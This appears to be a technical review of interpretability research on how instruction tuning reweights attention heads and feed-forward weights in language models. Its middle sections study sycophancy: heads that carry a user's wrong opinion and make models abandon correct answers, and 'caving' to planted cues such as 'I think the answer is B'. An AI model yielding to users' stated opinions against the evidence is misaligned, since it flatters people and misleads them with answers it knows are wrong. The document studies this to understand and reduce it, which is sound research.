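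Another problem is that the GloVe filter keeps only pairs of related words, but a model following an instruction has to connect it with words that may be unrelated to it. When a model translates a sentence about a cat into Spanish, a head may need to attend to "Translate" from the position of "gato". Those words are unlikely to have similar GloVe vectors, so the filter would discard the pair.

The method also covers only the query and key matrices, so it would miss any change in what a head copies. In HuatuoGPT, changes to the output matrices contributed more to accuracy than changes to the query and key matrices.

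Finally, the analysis only compares weights. Wu and colleagues didn't disable the changed heads or copy them into the base model, so the result can't show that the extra verb pairs make Vicuna better at following instructions.

### The attribution test measures the whole model

The same paper has a second piece of evidence, which does use prompts. It measures how much each word of the prompt affects each word of the response. The importance of prompt token $n$ for response token $y_m$ is the drop in that token's probability when the prompt token is missing:

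$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_{m,/n}).$$

$Z_m$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without token $n$. Rerunning the model without each token in turn would be slow, so the researchers estimated the drop in probability from its gradient with respect to the token's embedding.

Models are usually more confident about common words than rare ones, which makes raw scores hard to compare across the response. For each response token, the researchers therefore divided all the scores by the highest one, multiplied by 10 and rounded up. They then set every score of 7 or less to zero, so a prompt token counts only if its importance is more than 70% of the maximum. If $S_{n,m}$ are the remaining scores, the importance density of prompt token $n$ is

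$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\right)^{1/4}}.$$

A prompt token that scores 10 for a single response token has a density of 1. If it scores 10 for sixteen response tokens, its density is 8. The measure is therefore high for words that influence many parts of the response. (The paper says at one point that, for equal totals, a higher peak gives a higher density, but the formula does the opposite.)

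The test used 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 300 from LIMA and 80 from MT-Bench, all public collections. The researchers marked the instruction sentences by hand and judged whether each response followed them. A response with factual errors could still count as following the instruction. The table shows the average density of instruction words, further normalised to make prompts comparable.

| Prompts | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed |
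|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

Vicuna's density is 14% to 23% higher than LLaMA's on all three sets, and the largest p-value is 0.038, on MT-Bench. But the two models wrote different responses, and density is higher when a response follows the instruction. On Self-Instruct and LIMA, LLaMA's average density is close to that of Vicuna's responses that didn't follow the instruction. Much of the gap may reflect how often each model followed the instruction.

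The measure can also fail on individual responses. In one case, Vicuna kept restating the user's question without answering it. The question's words still had a high density because each repetition depended on them.

More importantly, the gradient passes through every attention and feed-forward module between the prompt and the response, so a higher density does not show which kind of module changed. In the earlier "Answer in French" example, the word "French" becomes more important to the answer whether training raises the head's attention or the neuron's gain. Wu and colleagues cite the result as support for training attention first when using LoRA, but the test is not enough to justify that recommendation.

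### An early direct measurement

A more direct approach is to run both models on the same text and compare their attention patterns. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* for LLaMA and two models trained from it, Alpaca and Vicuna, at 7 and 13 billion weights. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 instruction examples written by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

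The test sentences came from five English science articles. Gao and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of all heads in a layer and calculated how far two models' averages diverged:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, B_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B_i \,\|\, A_i)\right].$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two models' distributions of attention from word $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The baseline for judging which values were large was the divergence between two releases of Vicuna-13B that had the same training data but slightly different formatting and loss calculations.

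Only Vicuna-13B diverged from LLaMA by more than this reference value. Alpaca at both sizes and Vicuna-7B stayed below it, so instruction tuning changed their average attention less than a minor revision of the training recipe had changed Vicuna's. Model size mattered more, since the divergence between the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions exceeded the reference for LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

The researchers then put an instruction before each sentence, either "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:". This changed attention in all the models, including the untuned LLaMA, especially in the early layers. In deeper layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. It didn't grow in the same way when five random English words replaced the instruction.

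This is good evidence that tuned models respond differently to instructions, but it doesn't show that they attend more to the instruction itself. Gao and colleagues kept only the attention among the words of the original sentence and rescaled it to add up to one, so they measured how an instruction changes the way the model processes the text after it.

The result also doesn't confirm the word-pair analysis, which found its effect in the first eight layers. A head in a deep layer can change its attention pattern even if its own query and key weights stay the same, because every earlier module, including the feed-forward ones, affects its input. Averaging over heads can also hide a large change in one of them. If a single head in a layer of 32 raises its attention to a word from 0.1 to 0.8, the layer's average rises by only about 0.02.

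### Attention to instructions in later models

The differences are clearer when researchers measure selected heads. Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama models, the heads most important for following instructions attend substantially more to the instruction after tuning than in the base model.

Different kinds of post-training can also lead to different attention patterns. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) compares two tuned versions of Granite-4.1-3B, the standard instruct model and one trained with the LLMON method. On an example with distracting material, the two versions gave the intended instruction the same amount of attention through layer 20 but differed sharply from layer 22. The standard version gave the distractor more attention from layer 7 onwards. Because neither version is a base model, the comparison shows how changing the training recipe can affect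 attention but doesn't isolate the effect of post-training in general.

Tuning doesn't always raise attention to earlier text. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measured how much attention models give to earlier occurrences of a word, compared with attention spread evenly over the text. Base models consistently gave these positions more than an even share. Instruct models varied more, and in the Qwen2.5 instruct family the ratio fell as the models got larger, with the largest giving less than an even share.

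Attention to the user's text can even decrease after tuning. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models and their base versions on finding one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most made more errors after tuning, but made fewer when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that label each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's.

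They then looked at attention as a tuned model produces the first token of its answer. With the template, the share on the user's text fell in every model, and the share on the assistant's part rose. The decline is probably somewhat exaggerated because of how the researchers chose the heads. For each model, they examined one head in a middle layer, the one with the most attention to the user's text without the template. A head picked for its high value in one condition will tend to have a lower value in another.

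These results are compatible with greater attention to instructions. Nearly all of the user's text in the hidden-sentence test is irrelevant, so a head could attend more to the instruction and less to the rest.

### Raising attention without training

None of these comparisons shows that a change in attention causes a change in behaviour. *HIPO* (2026), which compares attention to system and user prompts before and after reinforcement learning in Qwen3-1.7B, warns that attention weights are not strict proof of causation.

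Researchers can test causation by changing the attention pattern while the model runs and leaving its weights alone. Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention to everything outside the user's text by a factor $\alpha$ below 1 and rescaled the total to one. If the user's text originally had a share $a$, its new share is

$$a' = \frac{a}{a + \alpha(1-a)}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the share rises to 0.53. In the French example, that would raise the push towards French from 0.4 to 2.1, just enough to make the base model answer in French without any training.

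*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes other ways to increase attention to the instruction. Its own method, InstaBoost, adds a fixed amount to the attention scores of all instruction tokens, in every head, before the softmax. Adding 2.3 has the same effect as setting $\alpha$ to 0.1. PASTA, an earlier method, reduces attention to other text in selected heads only, and SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention.

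Wang and colleagues steered one head in each layer of two Llama 2 chat models. The share of hidden keywords that the models recalled improved, but not to the level reached without the template:

| Model | With template | With template and steering | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.958 |

For the larger model, steering recovered about 45% of the loss. Steering slightly lowered both models' scores on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic. The 13B model's score fell from 46.2 to 45.8. Lower attention to the user's text therefore seems to explain part of the lost recall, but raising it can interfere with other abilities.

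Steering a base model is more relevant to instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which steering attention towards parts of the user's instructions allowed pretrained models to follow them without instruction tuning. This suggests that more attention to the instruction can be enough to produce some instruction following, but it doesn't show that ordinary tuning produces it the same way.

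### Which heads carry the task

Another approach is to look at what heads write into the residual stream. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified heads whose output, translated into words, names the task. For example, when a prompt asks for an antonym, these heads produce words such as "opposite" and "reverse". The instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B have more of these heads than the base versions for most tasks.

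Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, measured the causal effect of individual attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts where a short instruction, such as one asking for a country's capital, led to the right answer. They then replaced the instruction with uninformative text, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

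They ranked the heads by this effect and compared the top 20 for instructions with the top 20 for prompts that give worked examples. In the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples. In the tuned versions, the two groups were at almost the same depth. The heads that matter for instructions are therefore in earlier layers after tuning, as Wu and colleagues' result would suggest.

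But a head that helps the model perform the instructed task does not have to attend to the instruction verb. It could pick up the information from a later position, after other modules have processed the instruction. Davidson and colleagues treat Wu and colleagues' account as a possible explanation of their own results. They point out that if the account is right, the heads they identified should respond strongly to instruction words, but they did not test this.

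## Reweighting of attention heads that the base model already has

An attention head that matters in a tuned model may have had the same function in the base model or acquired it during post-training. Most head-by-head comparisons find that tuning mainly changes how strongly existing heads act. Locating the weights responsible is harder, because a head's behavior also changes when its input from earlier layers changes.

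### Comparing circuits between checkpoints

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Every head in a tuned model has a counterpart at the same place in the base model, and researchers usually compare the two models' circuits in four steps:

1. Choose a pair of prompts that lead to different answers, such as a question with and without a misleading hint.
2. Score each head by its causal effect on the answer, using activation patching between the two prompts or a faster estimate from gradients.
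3. Rank the heads in each model and keep the top ten or so.
4. Compare the two lists and the two sets of scores.

The usual measure of overlap between two lists $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two top-ten lists that share eight heads contain twelve different heads, so $J$ is 0.67. With nine shared heads, it is 0.82. The correlation between the scores uses all the heads, not just the top ones. Neither measure can be used to detect a uniform change in strength. If tuning doubled the effect of every head, the lists would still match and the correlation would be 1, but a line fitted to the tuned scores against the base scores would have a slope of 2.

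*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), an early comparison of this kind, examined entity tracking (following what a text says about each of several objects) in a base model and three fine-tuned versions. The base model's entity-tracking circuit remained after fine-tuning and worked the same way, with some extra components doing the same job. The paper also introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into the other.

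### Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares the heads that determine whether the model answers with a false statement from the prompt or a fact it has learned. A typical prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then asks the model to complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Context heads make "basketball" more likely, and memory heads make "soccer" more likely.

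The researchers used five methods: gradient scores for heads, gradient scores for the connections between components, an index of each head's role, ablation, and path patching, which traces an effect along chosen routes through the network. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement and how much the base and tuned circuits overlapped.

| Model | Followed, base | Followed, tuned | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections |
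|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Two random top-ten lists would rarely share more than one head, which is an overlap of about 0.05. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to treat an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as evidence of rewiring. They conclude that tuning "gates" the circuit, meaning it reweights the same heads. The connections are less stable, and their overlap depends on how many the comparison includes. In Gemma, it is 0.67 for the top 10 and 0.40 for the top 1,000.

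Ablation confirmed that the heads matter in both the base and tuned models. Disabling the five strongest context heads cut the rate of following the false statement by 83 percentage points in base Gemma and 34 points in tuned Gemma. Tuned Gemma followed the false statement less often to begin with, and relative to the original rates the cuts are almost the same, at 95% and 92%. The relative cuts are 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 46% and 38% in Llama. Disabling random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

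These results are better evidence that the heads stayed the same than that a change in their strength caused the new behaviour. The role index is

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are a head's pull towards the context answer and the memory answer. Its average barely moved in any model, and in Qwen it moved very slightly towards context, although behaviour moved sharply towards memory. The index also can't detect a change in strength, because doubling both pulls leaves $S$ the same.

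The behavioural change was also narrow. When a longer passage presented the same falsehood with supporting details, the base and tuned models all followed it at least 88% of the time.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

A clearer measurement of strength comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. For each head, they copied its output at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If $\Delta$ is the model's preference for its original answer over the user's, a head's effect is

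$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that restoring this head's output alone completely undoes the influence of the opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one group of heads, in layers 0 to 16, carries the opinion to the last position. A second group, from layer 17 onwards, retrieves the answer and matters even when there is no opinion. The researchers identified the retrieval heads by swapping the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without any social pressure.

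They then repeated the analysis on the base model. For both the base and tuned models, they replaced "I believe the answer is" with a plain assertion, because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned against base | 1.33 | 1.01 |
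| Mean effect of strongest ten, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Mean effect of strongest ten, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Instruction tuning barely changed retrieval but more than doubled the influence of the strongest opinion heads. That doubling probably overstates the change in opinion heads in general, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten early heads for their high scores in the tuned model, which favours heads whose scores happened to rise. The slope of 1.33 avoids this problem because it uses all the early heads.

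Each effect is a share of that model's own shift in preference, so a head whose effect doubles accounts for twice as much of the shift, but its output has not necessarily doubled in size. Only the tuned model used a chat template, which could explain part of the difference. As with any activation patching, the larger effects could come from the heads' own weights or from a stronger signal reaching them.

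### Stronger heads and newly important ones

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar increase in strength for learning from examples in the prompt. The study identified 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the instruct version without searching again. On prompts that used arbitrary symbols as labels, removing these heads hurt the instruct model exactly as much as removing every head.

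When the labels were words, the model's preference for an answer had two parts, one from the examples and one from the words' ordinary meaning. Both were about 2.5 times larger after tuning, so their ratio hardly changed. The 189 heads accounted for all of the part from the examples in the base model but only 79% of it in the instruct model, so other heads had gained some influence.

Training can change behaviour in opposite ways through the same heads. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained nine versions of one model with supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning) to see what made it rely more on evidence in the prompt. GRPO had little effect. Supervised tuning on conflicts and DPO both increased reliance on the prompt, the opposite of the change in the Messi example, and both largely used the starting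 model's heads. Before training, the researchers had measured a direction that reproduced 35% of DPO's gain when they added it to the starting model's activations.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) emphasizes new heads more. It maps "emergent" heads, which are part of a reasoning model's circuit after post-training but not before. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO produced far fewer of them than supervised tuning or distillation from a stronger model did.

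Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A head counts as emergent if its effect rises from just below a circuit's cut-off to just above it, although its role may have grown only slightly. Readers therefore need the heads' scores in the base model, as well as the list of new members, to tell whether tuning created a new function or strengthened an existing one.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, also found that more heads contribute to a task after tuning. They estimated each head's influence on the task by multiplying its attention weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly influence was spread across heads. The coefficient is 0 when all heads have the same influence and approaches 1 when a single head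 has nearly all of it. Supervised tuning lowered the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama-3-8B, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma-7B and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT-6.7B. Most of the change in the pattern of influence across heads came within the first steps of training.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tuning activates more heads. But the Gini coefficient measures only relative influence, so it would also fall if the dominant heads became weaker. Their evidence for reuse is stronger. Learning to solve maths problems with code changed the heads' influence by almost exactly a weighted sum of the changes from learning maths and code separately ($R^2 = 0.97$).

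### Heads that follow misleading cues

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one circuit through several stages of post-training. They added cues pointing to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B" or a fake earlier answer from the model, and counted how often a model gave up a correct answer, which they call caving. In three of the five models they tested, resetting the outputs of eight heads undid 69% to 92% of these errors across four types of cue. The circuit includes reader heads, which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and writer heads, which attend mostly elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer.

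Base models appear much less prone to caving when tested in chat format, because most of them rarely answer correctly there and so have few correct answers to give up. In plain text, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved on 75% of questions and its instruct version on 58%.

After LoRA tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the base model also gave the suggested wrong answer in chat format, on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of prompts. The rate was 80% for Tulu 3's instruction-tuned model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Intervening on the eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's instruct model undid 54% to 73% of the new errors, so the short training had mostly activated heads that already existed.

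Gupta and colleagues then tested the heads' weights directly by copying the base model's query and output weights for three reader heads and three writer heads into Tulu's instruction-tuned model. If tuning had built caving into those weights, the caving rate should have fallen, but it rose from 80% to between 81% and 82%. Copying a whole attention layer also made little difference.

In the other direction, copying only the tuned feed-forward weights of the first two layers into the base model raised its caving rate from 21% to 57%. This also raised its accuracy without a cue from 3% to 22%, so much of the effect may come from the base model handling the chat format better. Even so, a change in early feed-forward weights can affect a behaviour that depends on attention heads in the middle of the network.

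### Exchanging attention patterns

The same study also looked at reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training for Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In both, a cue raised the probability of the suggested wrong answer by about 7 percentage points more after this stage than before it, when the models had gone through DPO. To find out whether attention was responsible, the researchers exchanged attention patterns between the two checkpoints:

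1. Run the DPO checkpoint and the reinforcement learning checkpoint on the same prompt and record every attention pattern.
2. Choose six middle layers, just below the first layer that contains a reader head.
3. Run one checkpoint again, but replace its patterns in those layers with the other checkpoint's, for all heads and positions. Everything else uses the checkpoint's own weights.
4. Measure how far the effect of the cue moves towards the other checkpoint's level.

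If $S$ is the rise in the wrong answer's probability when the cue is present, the share transferred is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}.$$

In the table, the first number in each pair is for the reinforcement learning checkpoint with DPO patterns, and the second is for the DPO checkpoint with reinforcement learning patterns.

| Layers exchanged | Tulu | OLMo |
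|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Layer 17, with Tulu's main writer head | 0.68, 0.64 | – |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 0.88, 0.89 | – |
| Three layers with reader heads | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Random six-layer sets outside the circuit | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

The last row comes from a second control, because the first one failed in Tulu. The researchers had required the middle layers to transfer more than twice as much as any control set without middle or reader layers. But two random sets that included layer 17 transferred 0.63 to 0.74, about as much as the middle layers.

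Gupta and colleagues concluded that the difference can also act through the writer head in layer 17. They set a new rule and tested 20 more random sets per model, this time also excluding layer 17. None transferred as much as 0.3, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance to attention would produce the effect. However, the original prediction that the middle layers stand out from the rest of the network remains unsupported, and the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing results on the same questions.

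Layer 17's pattern in the donor already reflects what all the donor's earlier layers did, including the six middle ones. The two routes therefore overlap, which would explain why exchanging both sets together transfers 0.88 rather than the sum of 0.72 and 0.68.

The same issue limits what the experiment can show about weights. Suppose a head's query at one position is $q = W_Q x$ before reinforcement learning, and training changes both the matrix and the input $x$. The change in the query is

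$$q' - q = \Delta W_Q\, x + W_Q\, \Delta x + \Delta W_Q\, \Delta x.$$

Only the first term comes purely from the head's own weights, and the second comes entirely from changes in earlier modules. Swapping an attention pattern transfers the combined result of all three query terms and the matching key terms.

The researchers also exchanged queries, keys and values separately. Queries transferred the most (0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu and 0.54 to 0.57 in OLMo), but a query depends on the head's input as much as an attention pattern does. Isolating the effect of the weights would require patching the query and key weight matrices.

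In the swap, the receiving checkpoint keeps its own value, output and feed-forward weights in the six layers and all later layers, so most of the change in behaviour can occur without the donor's versions of those weights.

### Heads that read an empty thinking block

Reinforcement learning can also act through heads that detect which mode a model is in. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly. To request a direct answer, the chat template inserts an empty thinking block, an opening and a closing marker with only line breaks between them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in this direct mode. The 8B model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers became longer and more like its usual reasoning. The original model already scored 74% in thinking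 mode.

To find out what kept the original model in direct mode, the researchers stopped some attention heads from attending to the empty block. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 is the model's average internal state in direct mode and 1 is its state in thinking mode. Doing this to the 5% of heads that attended most to the block moved the 8B model to 0.78, while doing it to the same number of random heads moved it to only 0.03.

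They then copied individual heads' outputs from the trained model into the original as both processed the same text. In the 8B model, one head in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift in internal state caused by reinforcement learning. That head was also among those that attended most to the empty block, which received 25% of its attention. The head in the same position in the 4B model produced 37% of the shift, and a head in layer 19 of the 1.7B model produced 54%.

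This is good evidence that training worked through heads that already helped select the mode. But the percentages measure internal activations, not accuracy, and the effects of different heads aren't additive. Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the weight changes that caused the shift could be in either kind of module.

### A different way to infer the task

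The study of task representations by Davidson and colleagues complicates the simple reweighting account. Its method sums the average outputs of the 20 heads most important for a task to produce a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network can make a model perform the task without instructions or examples.

The heads that matter for instructions are mostly different from those that matter for worked examples. The two sets share 7 of 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after tuning. The shared heads also respond about as similarly to instructions and examples in tuned models as in base models. Yet function vectors built from instructions work much better in tuned models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training adds another way to infer the task and leaves the mechanism for learning from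 examples largely unchanged.

In their comparison of OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised tuning and again after DPO, but the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Cue-following in the same model family increased during that last stage, so different head-based behaviours can change at different points in post-training.

The new ability still seems to depend on parts of the base model. In three base models, adding the tuned model's instruction vector raised accuracy nearly to the level the same vector produced in the tuned model. The later layers of these base models could therefore already do the task when given the right signal, and post-training mainly improved how the model produces that signal from an instruction. In the Llama-3.2 models, however, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

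## Feed-forward layers and the claim that stored knowledge is rotated

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu and colleagues analyse attention and also argue that instruction tuning rotates the knowledge in feed-forward layers towards the tasks users ask for. Their evidence for this rotation is a small shift in the labels that ChatGPT gave to lists of words. Researchers who later compared directions in base and tuned weights found rotation in both attention and feed-forward matrices.

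### From weights to labelled concepts

If feed-forward layers are memories, what a layer has stored is the set of vectors its neurons write out, the columns $d_j$ of the down matrix. A single neuron often serves several unrelated purposes, so Wu and colleagues looked for the main directions along which a layer's vectors spread out:

1. Subtract the average vector $\bar d$ from every $d_j$ and form the covariance matrix $C = \sum_j (d_j-\bar d)(d_j-\bar d)^\top$.
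2. Find the principal components, the perpendicular directions $v$ for which $Cv = \lambda v$. A larger $\lambda$ means that the vectors vary more along $v$. Keep the 300 components with the largest $\lambda$, out of 4,096.
3. For each component, list the 15 words whose output embeddings reach furthest in that direction. (Output embeddings are the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens.) The candidate words came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, because LLaMA's own vocabulary contains many word fragments.
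4. Ask ChatGPT to name the concept behind each list, or to answer "Cannot Tell" if no concept covers more than half of the words.
5. Ask ChatGPT which user tasks the concept could help with, and whether it belongs to phonology (sounds), morphology (word forms), syntax or semantics.
6. Repeat the labelling five times and average the results.

ChatGPT labelled a list from Vicuna's last layer containing "CBT", "RTK" and "HRV" as medical abbreviations, and another containing "the", "theological" and "theology" as words starting with "the". It could name a concept for about 60% of the components in Vicuna's middle layers, and the rate was similar in LLaMA.

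The table shows the percentage of concepts in each category. The task percentages add up to more than 100 because one concept can suit several tasks.

| Category | LLaMA | Vicuna | p-value | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.47 | 53.50 | 0.015 | 54.10 | 53.53 | 0.195 |
| Coding | 28.64 | 29.45 | 0.035 | 29.72 | 31.90 | 0.00001 |
| Math | 5.04 | 5.21 | 0.519 | 4.75 | 5.31 | 0.005 |
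| Translation | 26.27 | 25.30 | 0.041 | 24.07 | 23.33 | 0.235 |
| Phonology | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.625 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| Morphology | 16.83 | 17.16 | 0.422 | 19.44 | 19.08 | 0.065 |
| Syntax | 7.52 | 7.16 | 0.255 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.145 |
| Semantics | 74.66 | 74.70 | 0.939 | 74.91 | 74.51 | 0.416 |

Coding is the only task that rises significantly in both families. Writing rises in Vicuna but not in Mistral-Instruct, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the Mistral base model was already strong at it. They interpret the fall in translation as Vicuna forgetting some of its knowledge of other languages. No linguistic level changes significantly in either family, so they conclude that tuning redirects knowledge towards user tasks without altering its linguistic structure.

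### Why the evidence is weak

The largest change is about two percentage points, or about six of a layer's 300 components. The number is smaller if the percentages leave out components that ChatGPT couldn't label.

The p-values reflect only the variation from asking the same ChatGPT model to label the same lists five times. A low p-value therefore means that labelling noise is unlikely to explain the difference between these two particular models. It doesn't mean that another tuned version of LLaMA would show the same shift. With eight categories per family, the simple correction for multiple tests again lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Mistral's results for coding and math fall below it, but none of LLaMA's do.

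The 300 components account for only 22.49% of the variance in the down matrix, and reaching 80% takes almost half of the components. The analysis therefore leaves out most of what these layers write.

Changes in individual layers don't form a clear trend either. For each of eight groups of four layers, the researchers listed the words whose frequency in ChatGPT's concept descriptions changed most between LLaMA and Vicuna. "Programming" is among the words that rose most in three groups and among those that fell most in four.

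The word lists also depend on the output embeddings, which tuning can change. If the lists were made with each model's own embeddings, a component's list could change even if the feed-forward layer did not.

"Rotation" is Wu and colleagues' interpretation of the changed labels, and they did not measure an angle. They also didn't apply the method to the output matrices of attention modules, which write to the residual stream in the same way, so the results can't show that the shift is specific to feed-forward layers.

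### What rotation means

Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the word a precise meaning. It splits any matrix into three parts:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are stretch factors, sorted from largest to smallest. An input along $v_i$ comes out along $u_i$, multiplied by $\sigma_i$. For a down matrix, the output directions are nearly the same as Wu and colleagues' principal components. The only difference is that Wu and colleagues first subtracted the average vector.

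Suppose a matrix triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second alone. Now turn its input and output directions by about 37°, an angle with cosine 0.8 and sine 0.6:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.28&0.96\\0.96&1.72\end{pmatrix}.$$

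Every entry has changed, but the singular values are still 3 and 1. This is a pure rotation, so the matrix now triples inputs along (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Multiplying $W_0$ by 0.9 would be pure scaling, which changes the singular values to 2.7 and 0.9 and keeps the directions.

A large angle doesn't always mean a large change, however. Consider a matrix with two nearly equal singular values, and add 0.01 to one entry:

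$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input directions rotate by 22.6° and the output directions by 22.4°, although the matrix still maps every input to almost the same output as before. It stretches all directions by nearly the same amount, so a tiny change can alter which direction it stretches most.

This also affects the concept analysis. The variance in the down matrices is spread smoothly over thousands of components, so neighbouring components have similar values of $\lambda$. A small update can mix them and produce different word lists while the layer's behaviour stays almost the same.

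### Singular values before and after tuning

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compares the SVDs of base and tuned weights for all four attention and three feed-forward matrices. It uses four base models, each with an instruct version and a reasoning version. DeepSeek made the reasoning versions by training the base models on long worked solutions from its R1 model.

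The table shows the average ratio of tuned to base singular values, leaving out the smallest 10%. Where a column covers several matrices, it gives the range of their averages.

| Base model | Version | Query, key, value | Output | Gate, up, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruct | 0.903–0.908 | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| | Reasoning | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 | 0.969–0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 0.904–0.910 | 0.906 | 0.902–0.903 |
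| | Reasoning | 0.974–0.984 | 1.380 | 0.984–0.985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 0.995–0.996 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| | Reasoning | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 | 0.999–1.004 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | Reasoning | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 | 0.991–0.992 |

In the instruct models, attention and feed-forward matrices scale by almost the same factor, and the ratios barely vary between layers. He and Cao compare this scaling to a temperature setting. Multiplying both the query and key matrices by $\alpha$ multiplies attention scores by $\alpha^2$, so a factor of 0.9 reduces the scores to 81% of their original values and spreads attention more evenly. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, could also cause the scaling.

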